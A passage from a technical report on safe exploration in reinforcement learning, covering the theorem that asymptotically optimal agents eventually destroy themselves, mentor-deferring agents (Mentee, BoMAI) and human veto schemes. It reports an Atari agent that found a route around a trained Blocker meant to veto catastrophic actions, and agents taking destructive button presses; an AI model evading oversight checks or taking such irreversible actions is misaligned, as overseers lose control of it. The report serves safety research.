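An agent that has to explore until it becomes optimal is at risk if a single experiment can ruin it. The simplest case is the two-door example from the start of this report, known in the literature as the heaven-or-hell problem. One door leads to full reward forever and the other to none. The agent has seen nothing that would help it tell the doors apart, and it can choose only once.

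If each door is equally likely to be the good one, every agent has an expected regret of at least $T/2$ over $T$ steps, whether or not it randomises. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that this holds even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which door is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains that an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. The paper lists three ways out: assume that the agent can recover from every error, tell it in advance what is dangerous, or let it ask for help. An agent that has to become optimal in every computable environment has none of these.

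The conflict is clearer if there is also a safe option. The machine from the last section gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a button that either raises this to 1 forever or breaks the machine. Suppose an agent must become asymptotically optimal in both cases. If the button is good, the agent must press it at some point with probability 1, because otherwise it would keep getting 0.5 less per step than it could. The two cases look identical until the agent presses the button, so it behaves the same way in both and must also press the button with probability 1 when doing so breaks the machine. Leike concludes, in wording that Toby Ord suggested, that without recoverability an agent either "gets caught in a trap" or isn't asymptotically optimal.

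### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2020. Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

The condition about reward is the "No Heaven" assumption:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

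The assumption allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. A machine whose rewards alternate between 1 and 0 satisfies it, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value never rises above 0.53. The assumption fails in tasks that an agent can master completely, such as labelling step numbers "prime" or "composite", where answering correctly at every step has a value of 1. An agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has little to gain from exploring and may stop. But according to Cohen and colleagues, the known agents of this kind (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) keep trying everything even then.

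"Accessible" also has a precise meaning. An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable plan $\pi^E$, a type of situation $\tau$ that a program can recognise, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $\tau$ keeps recurring forever and

$$P^{\pi^E}_\mu\big(E \text{ happens within } k \text{ steps} \,\big|\, h_{<t}\big) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h_{<t} \in \tau.$$

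Suppose a robot works on a flat roof and keeps coming back to an unguarded edge. If driving along the edge for ten steps always carries at least a 1% risk of falling, then falling is accessible infinitely often. Falling becomes inaccessible if no combination of actions, number of steps and minimum risk meets this condition, for example because someone builds a wall.

### Why the agent has to try everything

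The theorem depends on a lemma that Cohen and colleagues call "Try Everything." If a recognisable situation recurs forever, then for every computable plan and every length $m$, a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow the plan for $m$ steps in a row from that situation, with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction and uses an imagined environment. The first case is a one-step plan. Suppose the robot has driven one step along the edge three times and never does so again, although it keeps returning there.

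1. Imagine an environment that matches the true one in every detail until the robot takes that step for the fourth time, and from then on gives a reward of 1 forever. A program for the true environment plus a counter can compute it, so the robot has to become optimal there too.
2. The robot never takes the step a fourth time. It therefore sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.
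3. Each time the robot is at the edge in the imagined environment, taking the step has a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the robot does instead eventually stays below some level less than 1.
4. The robot comes back to the edge infinitely often, so a gap of at least some fixed size keeps recurring. This contradicts strong optimality in the imagined environment.

The same argument works for any number in place of three, so the robot must take the step infinitely often.

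Longer plans need a further argument, because the robot may not start a ten-step plan just to reach heaven at the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward on the way, heaven after ten steps is worth only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ at the start, and the robot may already be getting 0.5. But in other imagined environments, heaven comes after the first step alone, so the robot takes the first step infinitely often. After each of these first steps, a second step might lead to heaven, so the robot also takes the second step infinitely often, and so on up to the tenth.

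The agent's guarantee covers all of these environments, even those to which its prior gives almost no weight. Orseau's proof used a similar environment, where AIXI misses a reward because it has stopped exploring, so an agent that never misses such a reward has to keep exploring.

The theorem then follows. If falling stays accessible, the robot makes infinitely many separate ten-step drives along the edge, each with a risk of at least $\varepsilon$. The probability of surviving $N$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this bound is about 37% for 100 drives and 0.004% for 1,000.

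This argument does not establish how long an agent will survive. The drives may become extremely rare, and an agent such as Inq, which hardly ever completes a ten-step expedition, might survive for an astronomically long time.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent gets destroyed. They deliberately don't settle on one definition. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Both definitions have odd cases, such as an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to keep running on another machine. They also suggest defining the event by a person's judgement, as the set of all histories at which a particular human, shown the record, would say with more than 90% probability that the agent seems to have been destroyed. The theorem covers all of these definitions because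 it applies to every event. For example, the agent will also eventually injure a bystander if doing so stays accessible.

They call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They admit that the word is wrong for a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have lost a huge amount of ability if it could not destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person the means to do so.

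This second outcome seems less bleak than the word "incapacitated" suggests. Suppose the roof's owners keep improving it, so that each drive along the edge carries half the risk of the one before, starting from 1%. The robot then has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. It could fall on any drive, but falling counts as inaccessible because the risk doesn't stay above any fixed $\varepsilon$. So some "incapacitated" agents are fully capable, and other people have made their world safe. The theorem rules out an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal and survives forever alongside a danger that doesn't fade.

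Weakly optimal agents get slightly more room. Their shortfall has to vanish only on average over time, so a missed opportunity counts against them only if it recurs on a positive fraction of steps. The weaker theorem therefore says that every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, where the situation $\tau$ must satisfy

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\#\{k \le t : h_{<k} \in \tau\} > 0.$$

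A robot must keep driving along the edge if it reaches it once every 100 steps, but need not if it reaches it only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Cohen and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents' priors gave every unseen cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, but they still explored until they fell into one. The programs planned only six steps ahead and the grid was tiny, so this is more an illustration than a test of the theorem. The result is consistent with Leike and Hutter's 2015 criticism that BayesExp has to take actions it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

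### Optimal at the bottom of the trap

Once the robot has fallen and broken, it counts as asymptotically optimal, like the agent behind the wrong door, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noted this when they introduced the definition in 2011, and thought it was unavoidable when learning in environments with traps. In their paper on Inq, Cohen and colleagues mention an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal "but not very useful", since it destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on.

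Traps even make the standard easier to meet, because a trapped agent has nothing left to learn. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent can become weakly optimal by steering into a trap. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this is a flaw because an agent that knew the best policy from the start might have gone elsewhere and earned far more.

Low regret is impossible in general when there are traps, and Bayes-optimality depends on the prior. In his thesis, Leike reviewed the proposed notions of optimality and found that only asymptotic optimality was attainable, nontrivial and independent of the prior, which made it an appealing standard. It also looks modest, since the agent only has to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in.

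The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is incompatible with caution, even though it is a much weaker requirement than low regret. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in trap-free environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Leike and colleagues had warned informally that an asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore every trap, in case it contains "hidden treasure", and *AIXIjs* (2017) made the same point. Cohen and colleagues proved the claim and identified the conditions under which it holds.

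They also criticise the usual way of avoiding the problem, by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Algorithms built for Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but an algorithm built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because the assumption rules out catastrophic failure.

### Is asymptotic optimality worth wanting?

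Adding exploration is still a standard remedy for AIXI's failure to become optimal. Meulemans and colleagues recommended it in 2025, with Thompson sampling as their example. Cohen thinks exploration isn't safe, and that a person or some other trusted party should do it instead of the agents. The 2020 paper compares this to parenting, in which adults keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child's experiments may break an arm but not a neck.

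Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, questioned this lesson. The paper itself says that AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and calls this reasonable, so he asked why we shouldn't conclude that agents should be Bayes-optimal instead of asymptotically optimal.

The button example supports Dai's view. If an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the button is good, pressing it has an expected value of 0.1, against 0.5 for leaving it alone. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore leaves it alone, while the asymptotically optimal agent eventually presses it regardless of the odds. Orseau's result, which seemed to show a defect in AIXI, also means that the destruction theorem doesn't apply to AIXI.

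Cohen replied that little can be said about how far a Bayesian agent will explore, or how much it will learn, because both depend on the prior. Almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing guarantees that it strikes the right balance.

Leike and Hutter's theorems support this reply, and one is stronger than the earlier result about the dogmatic prior. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior under which only that policy's actions are optimal throughout the agent's life. This holds even for a policy of driving off the roof at the first opportunity. Another universal prior makes all policies equally good for the whole lifetime, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

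But these results are an argument for choosing the prior carefully, which is consistent with Dai's position. In a thought experiment from an older debate about AIXI, two theories of physics fit all the observations so far, and a test could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. An agent has to decide whether to run the test based on how probable the first theory is. No fixed minimum rate of exploration could give the right answer, and an agent with a good prior would not need one.

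Dai seems right that, with a sensible prior, Bayes-optimality is the better of the two kinds of optimality wherever mistakes are permanent. Cohen is right that it doesn't make the agent safe, and bad priors are not the only reason. At the two doors, an agent with a sensible prior of one half still has an expected regret of $T/2$. To reduce that regret, it needs help from someone who knows which door is good, since it can't work this out by reasoning better. The two proposals are also compatible, since the child in Cohen's simplest version of parenting is a Bayes-optimal agent.

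Cohen's advice not to explore at all goes too far. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, points out that a person can try an unfamiliar food without knowing whether it will taste good, while being confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent with a good enough model could likewise limit itself to experiments it is confident are safe. It would have to give up asymptotic optimality, but the theorem already gives a reason to do that. Shah also notes that if the agent must never cause a certain kind of harm while exploring, the mentor must already be able to avoid that harm.

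Another critic objected that the theorem is about an agent that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know that the laws won't change, the critic argued, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainty forces the same choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it. For example, a society that slowed down some areas of science for fear of what it might discover would be giving up knowledge for safety.

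The objection works against the lemma, because the proof requires the imagined environments to be in the class. If the class leaves out worlds where the fourth drive along a roof leads to endless high reward, nothing forces the robot to make that drive. But the objection doesn't remove the conflict. The button example used only two environments, neither of them bizarre, and an agent that has to become optimal in both will break the machine if the button is bad.

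The critic's description is also closer to Bayesian reasoning than to asymptotic optimality. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can act on being "pretty sure", but an asymptotically optimal agent must treat a possibility with a probability of one in a trillion exactly like one with a probability of a half. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump, but he thought flying was unlikely and never tested it, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out.

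A weaker guarantee might still be useful without forcing the agent to try everything. One participant in the discussion looked for one but kept returning to maximising expected reward, because any requirement to do well across a range of likely environments leads to it. Cohen's only suggestion was to measure the agent against a mentor instead of the best attainable value.

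## How can an agent match or beat a mentor that explores for it?

In the paper that contains the destruction theorem, Cohen and colleagues also describe Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action by default, but at some steps it defers and the mentor chooses instead. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point, and it defers less and less often.

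It is hard to decide when an agent should defer to its mentor. An agent that always defers performs exactly like its mentor, but it uses up the mentor's time and can never do better. If it never defers, it may miss something the mentor would have shown it. According to Cohen and colleagues' review of the field, earlier agents asked for help when their options looked about equally good, when a low reward seemed likely, or when the situation was unlike any they knew. Mentee instead asks when it expects to learn something.

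### Beliefs about the world and about the mentor

Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, whoever is acting. Its beliefs about the mentor change only when the mentor acts:

$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\,e_k=1}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}),$$

where $e_k = 1$ marks the steps at which Mentee deferred. Suppose that Mentee faces the two arms from the start of this report and thinks the mentor either always pulls A or flips a coin, with equal probability. If the mentor pulls A three times, the probability of "always A" rises to 8/9. If Mentee pulls A three times itself, it learns nothing about the mentor.

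Both priors must have finite entropy, and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$ must have a positive prior weight, as the true environment must.

Mentee treats the environment and the mentor's policy as independent, so the weight of any pair of them is the product of their separate weights. It therefore learns about the environment only from what happens after an action, not from the mentor's avoidance of one. If the mentor always steers around a patch of floor, Mentee learns to predict the detour but doesn't conclude that the floor is dangerous.

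### The probability of deferring

Mentee measures what it would learn from a stretch of history $h'$, with the mentor in control throughout, by how far its joint beliefs would move:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<t}h')\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<t})}.$$

It can't know in advance what the mentor will do or what will follow, so it averages over its current beliefs about both. Write $G_m(h_{<t})$ for the resulting expected information gain from $m$ steps under the mentor. The probability of deferring at step $t$ is then

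$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{m(m+1)}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k<m} g_m(h_{<t-k})\right], \qquad g_m(h) = \min\{1,\ \eta\,G_m(h)/m\},$$

leaving out any $k$ that would reach back before the agent's first step.

The sum over $m$ covers stretches of every length because ten steps under the mentor may be useful even when one step is not. For example, the mentor may be about to walk down a familiar corridor to a room the agent has never seen.

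Dividing $G_m$ by $m$ gives the expected information per step. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily the agent defers to the mentor to gain that information, and the minimum caps the result at 1.

Each length $m$ has $m$ terms, whose weights add up to $1/(m(m+1))$. One-step stretches can therefore contribute at most 1/2 to the probability of deferring, two-step stretches 1/6 and three-step stretches 1/12. The weights for all lengths add up to 1.

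The index $k$ counts steps back in time, so $G_m(h_{<t-k})$ is how much the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from a stretch that would still be under way now. These terms keep the probability of deferring from dropping sharply partway through a stretch. Cohen and colleagues gave Inq the same feature for the same reason.

The rule is close to Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan available, while Mentee learns from whatever the mentor does. Mentee also completes long stretches of exploration much more often, because every term in its sum adds to the probability of deferring to the mentor, whereas Inq's expeditions require different actions and it can follow only one at a time. When Mentee's total probability of deferring is 1/2, it follows the mentor for three steps in a row one time in eight, while Inq completes a three-step expedition at most one time in 47,000.

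In the two-armed bandit example, arm B has failed once, the agent gives it a probability of 0.079 of being the good machine, and a purely Bayes-optimal agent would never pull it again. Suppose Mentee knows that its mentor chooses an arm by coin flip at every step, with $\eta = 1$ and information measured in bits. Another pull of B is worth about 0.28 bits, so one step under the mentor is worth 0.14. Summed over all the lengths, the probability that Mentee defers is about 11%, so the mentor pulls B roughly once every 18 steps. Pulls of A don't change the agent's beliefs, so this rate stays the same until B's next pull. If B fails again, the probability of deferring soon drops to about 3.5%. If B pays, it must be good, so there is nothing left to learn and Mentee stops deferring.

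### Two theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee under the assumptions above, if the effective horizon also stays bounded. Both hold with probability 1. The first is that the probability of deferring goes to zero:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

The second compares Mentee's policy $\pi^M$ with the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0.$$

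For any margin, such as 0.01, there is a time after which Mentee's value is never more than that margin below the mentor's. This doesn't limit how far Mentee's value can exceed the mentor's.

The proof has four steps.

1. **The agent runs out of things to learn.** Write $\rho_m(h_{<t})$ for what a stretch of $m$ steps starting now adds to the probability of deferring. Mentee follows the mentor for the whole stretch with probability at least $\rho_m^m$, and its expected information gain from doing so is at least proportional to $\rho_m$. The total it can learn is finite, so by the argument already used for Inq,
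$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_m(h_{<t})^{m+1}\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{m^2(m+1)\,w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}.$$
Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the two priors added together. Each $\rho_m$ therefore goes to zero, and so does their sum, which is the first theorem.

2. **The agent predicts the mentor's course correctly.** If the expected information gain from following the mentor is close to zero, the agent's predictions about what would happen under the mentor must be nearly right. For any particular sequence of $m$ steps, the squared error in its probability is at most $G_m$, in natural units, divided by the current weight of the true environment and the true mentor policy together. If that weight is 0.1 and $G_m$ is 0.001, the error is at most 0.1. With probability 1 the weight stays above some positive number, so the error goes to zero along with $G_m$.

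3. **The agent predicts its own course correctly.** This is the usual convergence of a Bayesian agent's predictions under the policy it follows. Since deferring fades out, it applies to the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*$ that Mentee follows when it acts for itself.

4. **The agent takes the better course.** The Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high a value in the mixture as the mentor's policy. Combining this with the two kinds of accurate prediction gives
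$$V^{\pi^h}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^h}_\xi \le V^{\pi^*}_\xi \approx V^{\pi^*}_\mu.$$

If each of the two estimates is within 0.05 of the truth, Mentee does at most 0.1 worse than the mentor. An agent that did worse than the mentor for long would detect this and change its behavior.

### What goes wrong if deferring stops too soon

The second step is the fragile one, because it relies on a low probability of deferring as evidence that the agent has little left to learn from the mentor in Mentee. If the agent stops deferring for any other reason, this inference fails and its estimate of the mentor can be badly wrong.

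Suppose the agent in the bandit stops deferring after B's first failure, but B is good. The agent then values the coin-flipping mentor at $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.079 \times 0.8 \approx 0.28$, while the mentor's true value is 0.65. It correctly estimates its own value as 0.5. Since 0.5 is greater than 0.28, the agent has no reason to resume deferring, and its value stays 0.15 below the mentor's.

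A fixed schedule can fail in the same way. An agent that defers to the mentor at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ rarely defers twice in a row, just as random actions that become less frequent over time rarely occur twice in a row. If the mentor's skill lies in a ten-step manoeuvre, the agent will almost certainly never defer for long enough to complete it.

Ebtekar and Cohen make a fixed schedule work by having their agent hand control to a mentor for long stretches. At step $t$ the agent starts a stretch with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each stretch lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, at step one million, this is a 1% chance of starting a stretch of 23 steps. Unlike Mentee's theorems, their result gives a rate: over $T$ steps, the expected number of steps on which the agent falls short by a given margin grows more slowly than roughly $T^{2/3}$. But such steps may keep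 occurring forever, whereas Mentee eventually stops falling short by that margin.

### When the agent beats its mentor

The second theorem guarantees only that Mentee will match its mentor. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes Mentee as an agent that eventually learns to outperform its mentor, which is more than the theorem guarantees. If the mentor in the bandit always pulls A, and Mentee knows this, Mentee learns nothing by deferring. It then abandons B after one failure, like any Bayes-optimal agent, and earns 0.5 forever, the same as the mentor.

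A mentor that varies its choices is more useful. By watching the coin-flipper, Mentee learns whether B is good, and then pulls the better arm every time. Mentee earns 0.8 a step if B is good, compared with the mentor's 0.65, and 0.5 if B is a dud, compared with the mentor's 0.25. The agent learns as much from the mentor's bad choices as from its good ones, but has to repeat only the good ones.

The proof can be extended to give a stronger result. Suppose that in every situation the mentor never takes some actions and takes each of the others with probability at least $p$. Then the mentor follows any given sequence of $m$ of its possible actions with probability at least $p^m$. If the agent is wrong about where that sequence leads, its predictions about the mentor are off by at least $p^m$ times that error. Those predictions become accurate, so the error must vanish too. Mentee therefore eventually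 does at least as well as the best policy that uses only actions the mentor might take. This may take extremely long, because $p^m$ is tiny for long sequences.

If the mentor rules out no actions, the same reasoning shows that Mentee is asymptotically optimal, so the destruction theorem applies to it. The safety of Mentee's exploration therefore depends on which actions its mentor refuses to take.

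### BoMAI, an earlier agent that works in episodes

Cohen and Hutter had already used a deferral rule of this kind for BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed so that it would have no incentive to seek power. "Boxed" refers to the sealed room in which it runs, and "myopic" to its aim, which is to maximise reward within the current episode only. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. At the start, BoMAI makes a single random choice between acting for itself and letting a human mentor act for the whole episode. The probability of deferring is

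$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain from episode } i\}.$$

This rule is much simpler than Mentee's because an agent that commits to a whole episode doesn't need to allow for stretches that it might abandon halfway. It also permits a stronger result about how fast deferring fades. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that

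$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected number of deferred episodes among the first $N$ is at most the square root of the product of $N$ and this bound. With 1,024 equally likely combinations of environment and mentor (10 bits of entropy) and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 1,024. In a million episodes, BoMAI would defer in at most about 32,000 on average, or 3%.

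When BoMAI acts for itself, it picks the single most probable environment at the start of the episode and maximises expected reward as if that environment were the true one. It uses the mixture only to decide when to defer. Acting on a single model can make an agent reckless. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a button has a 60% chance of raising this to 0.8 and a 40% chance of breaking the machine. Averaged over both models, pressing the button is worth 0.48 per step, so an agent that uses the mixture leaves it alone, while an agent that acts on the most probable model expects 0.8 and presses it.

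BoMAI still matches its mentor in the limit. For any given margin, its expected reward is within that margin of what the mentor would get in the same episode, or higher, in all but finitely many episodes. The proof is similar to Mentee's, but it has to show that the most probable model becomes accurate about what happens when the mentor acts. This model always has at least as much weight as the true environment. If the two disagreed about what happens when the mentor acts, an episode with the mentor in control would shift their relative weights, so the expected information gain would stay above zero and BoMAI would keep deferring to the mentor.

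Relying on one model makes the bound much weaker. Suppose the truth has a weight of 0.1 and the agent is wrong by 0.3 about the probability of some outcome. Mentee's proof then guarantees that at least 0.013 bits of information remain to be gained, while BoMAI's guarantees only about 0.000006 bits.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call their result "human-level intelligence". They speculate that BoMAI would be vastly superhuman, because no person learns everything that could be learned from what they observe, but the theorem doesn't establish this. They also suggest that many copies could share one mentor, or that the designers could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

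### A test in a small grid

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the same 10-by-10 grids full of traps in which Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had failed. The rewarding cells were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose with equal probability among some subset of the four directions, but Mentee did not know which subset.

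Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than any of the three exploring agents or its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Mentee learned from the mentor which cells were safe, then returned to the good ones by itself. Results with other random seeds were similar.

The test supports the basic idea, but it was fairly easy. The agents assigned every unseen cell at least a one-in-four chance of holding a −30 trap, so entering such a cell meant an expected loss of at least 7.5 per step forever, against a possible gain of less than 1. A Bayes-optimal planner with these beliefs stays out of unseen cells even without advice. Mentee's own steps were therefore safe largely because its prior was so pessimistic, and we learn little from the experiment about what would happen with a more optimistic prior.

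Cohen and colleagues also report that Mentee's deferring faded slowly, and that its approximate planner was slow to return to the rewarding cells after the mentor had led it away. The deferral rule may be part of the reason. Mentee began with about 391 bits of uncertainty about the mentor, from 15 possible subsets of directions for each of 100 cells, and about 200 bits about the grid. Most of what it could learn by deferring was therefore about the mentor's habits, many of which don't affect reward.

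### What the theorems leave unprotected

The second theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from the history Mentee has reached, which may be bad. Suppose that a machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a button that breaks it. The mentor knows this and never presses the button, but Mentee assigns a probability of 0.6 to the button raising the reward to 1. If Mentee already knows that the mentor never presses the button, it expects to learn nothing by deferring, and it can't treat the mentor's restraint as evidence that the button is harmful. So it presses the button on the first step and gets no reward from then on. The theorem still holds, because the mentor couldn't get any reward from the broken machine either.

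If the mentor had been in control from the start, it would have earned 0.5 per step forever. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing the total reward that the agent and the mentor each collect from the same starting state.

As the example shows, an exploiting step can be fatal. Cohen and colleagues guarantee the safety of the agent's exploration, but they state that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". They present Mentee as an existence proof that an agent in a general environment can match its mentor while deferring to it less and less.

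The mentor's exploration can be unsafe because Mentee decides at every step whether to defer, so it may take back control in the middle of something the mentor has begun. For example, a pilot who starts a landing expecting to finish it is not a safe mentor for an agent that might take over at 50 feet. The mentor has to choose actions that are safe whatever the agent does next, or the agent has to defer for longer stretches, as BoMAI does.

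### Mentors who act and overseers who veto

Another way to use a human is to let the agent explore for itself while the human blocks anything dangerous. The standard early example is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A person watched an agent learn three Atari games. Whenever the agent tried a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over.

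The researchers counted it as a catastrophe if the agent moved its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lost a life on the first level of Road Runner. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, while unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand in each of those two games. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate deaths.

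An early version of the Road Runner Blocker shows how vetoes can fail. The agent could replay part of the first level for extra points by dying at the right moment. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer, a position that apparently looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The destruction theorem suggests that this problem is general. A Blocker with a gap that the agent can reach repeatedly is part of a dangerous environment, and an agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal will go through the gap with probability 1, unless it can get near-maximal reward forever.

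Vetoing also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time per judgement by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see and the number of frames per catastrophe. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the danger, it would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and the estimate would rise to about 110 days. Replacing vetoes with penalties didn't work, because agents that were penalised but never blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because they periodically forgot how bad the catastrophes were.

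An overseer has to recognise every dangerous action that the agent might propose, whereas a mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, only has to know one safe action. Cohen and colleagues concede that vetoing is better if the overseer can recognise risky actions, since it disturbs the agent less. But they expect that in complex environments some dangerous sequences of actions will be so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would neither carry them out nor recognise them as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment without any skill at the game, but often the fatal error comes much earlier and looks harmless at the time.

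On the other hand, an overseer checks every action, while a mentor controls only the steps at which the agent defers. An overseer who understood the button would have saved Mentee's machine. The two methods protect against different mistakes, and a designer can use both.

In later work on robots, the human usually takes over and acts. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, most of which rely on the human to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger triggers a takeover based on novelty and risk. HIL-SERL, which combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, stores the human's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. In the system *UniIntervene++* proposes, a second learning agent decides when to step in, supplies the correction and returns control, with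 the human only as a backup.

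## Can pessimism stop the agent from doing what its mentor never would?

Mentee broke its machine because it thought the button would probably help, and Cohen and colleagues' safety guarantee covered only its exploration. A pessimistic agent would not have pressed the button, because it judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible. Cohen has helped to design two pessimistic agents, each with a mentor to do the exploring. The 2020 agent plans for the worst case over a set of likely environments. The 2026 agent averages over environments as usual, but believes that rewards could be far lower than they ever are.

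### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a single setting, $\beta$, between 0 and 1. At each step the agent ranks the environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. Write $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ for this set. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst case:

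$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

Mentee gave the button a 60% chance of raising the machine's reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. Suppose that in the other 40% of cases the button breaks the machine. A Bayes-optimal agent values pressing at 0.6, so it presses. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ has both possibilities in its set, so its worst case for pressing is 0 and it leaves the button alone. With $\beta = 0.5$, the set contains only the likelier environment and the agent presses. Even the agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would press if it thought the chance of breakage was below 5%.

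Planning for the worst case over the whole class wouldn't work. In a large class, every action leads to disaster in some environment, so all actions would look equally bad. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which Chris Gaskett found that a related form of extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

A pessimist avoids exploring, so it needs a mentor. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one mentor policy from its posterior and computes $X$, the value of that policy in that environment. It defers if $X > Y + Z$, where $Y$ is its own worst-case value and $Z$ is a random positive number, for instance uniform between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever $Y = 0$, meaning that every plan it could make might earn nothing.

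In the bandit, after arm B's first failure, arm A still gives a sure 0.5, so $Y = 0.5$. A mentor who picks arms by coin flip is worth 0.65 if B is good and 0.25 if B is a dud, and the agent gives B a 0.079 probability of being good. The agent can defer only if it draws "B is good" and $Z$ is below 0.15, which happens on about 0.6% of steps. Mentee would defer on about 11%. The pessimist defers only when the mentor might earn more, so it doesn't use the mentor's time to learn habits that don't affect reward.

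### Pessimism that fades on familiar ground

Cohen and Hutter prove two limit results, both with probability 1. The agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ would from the same history,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0,$$

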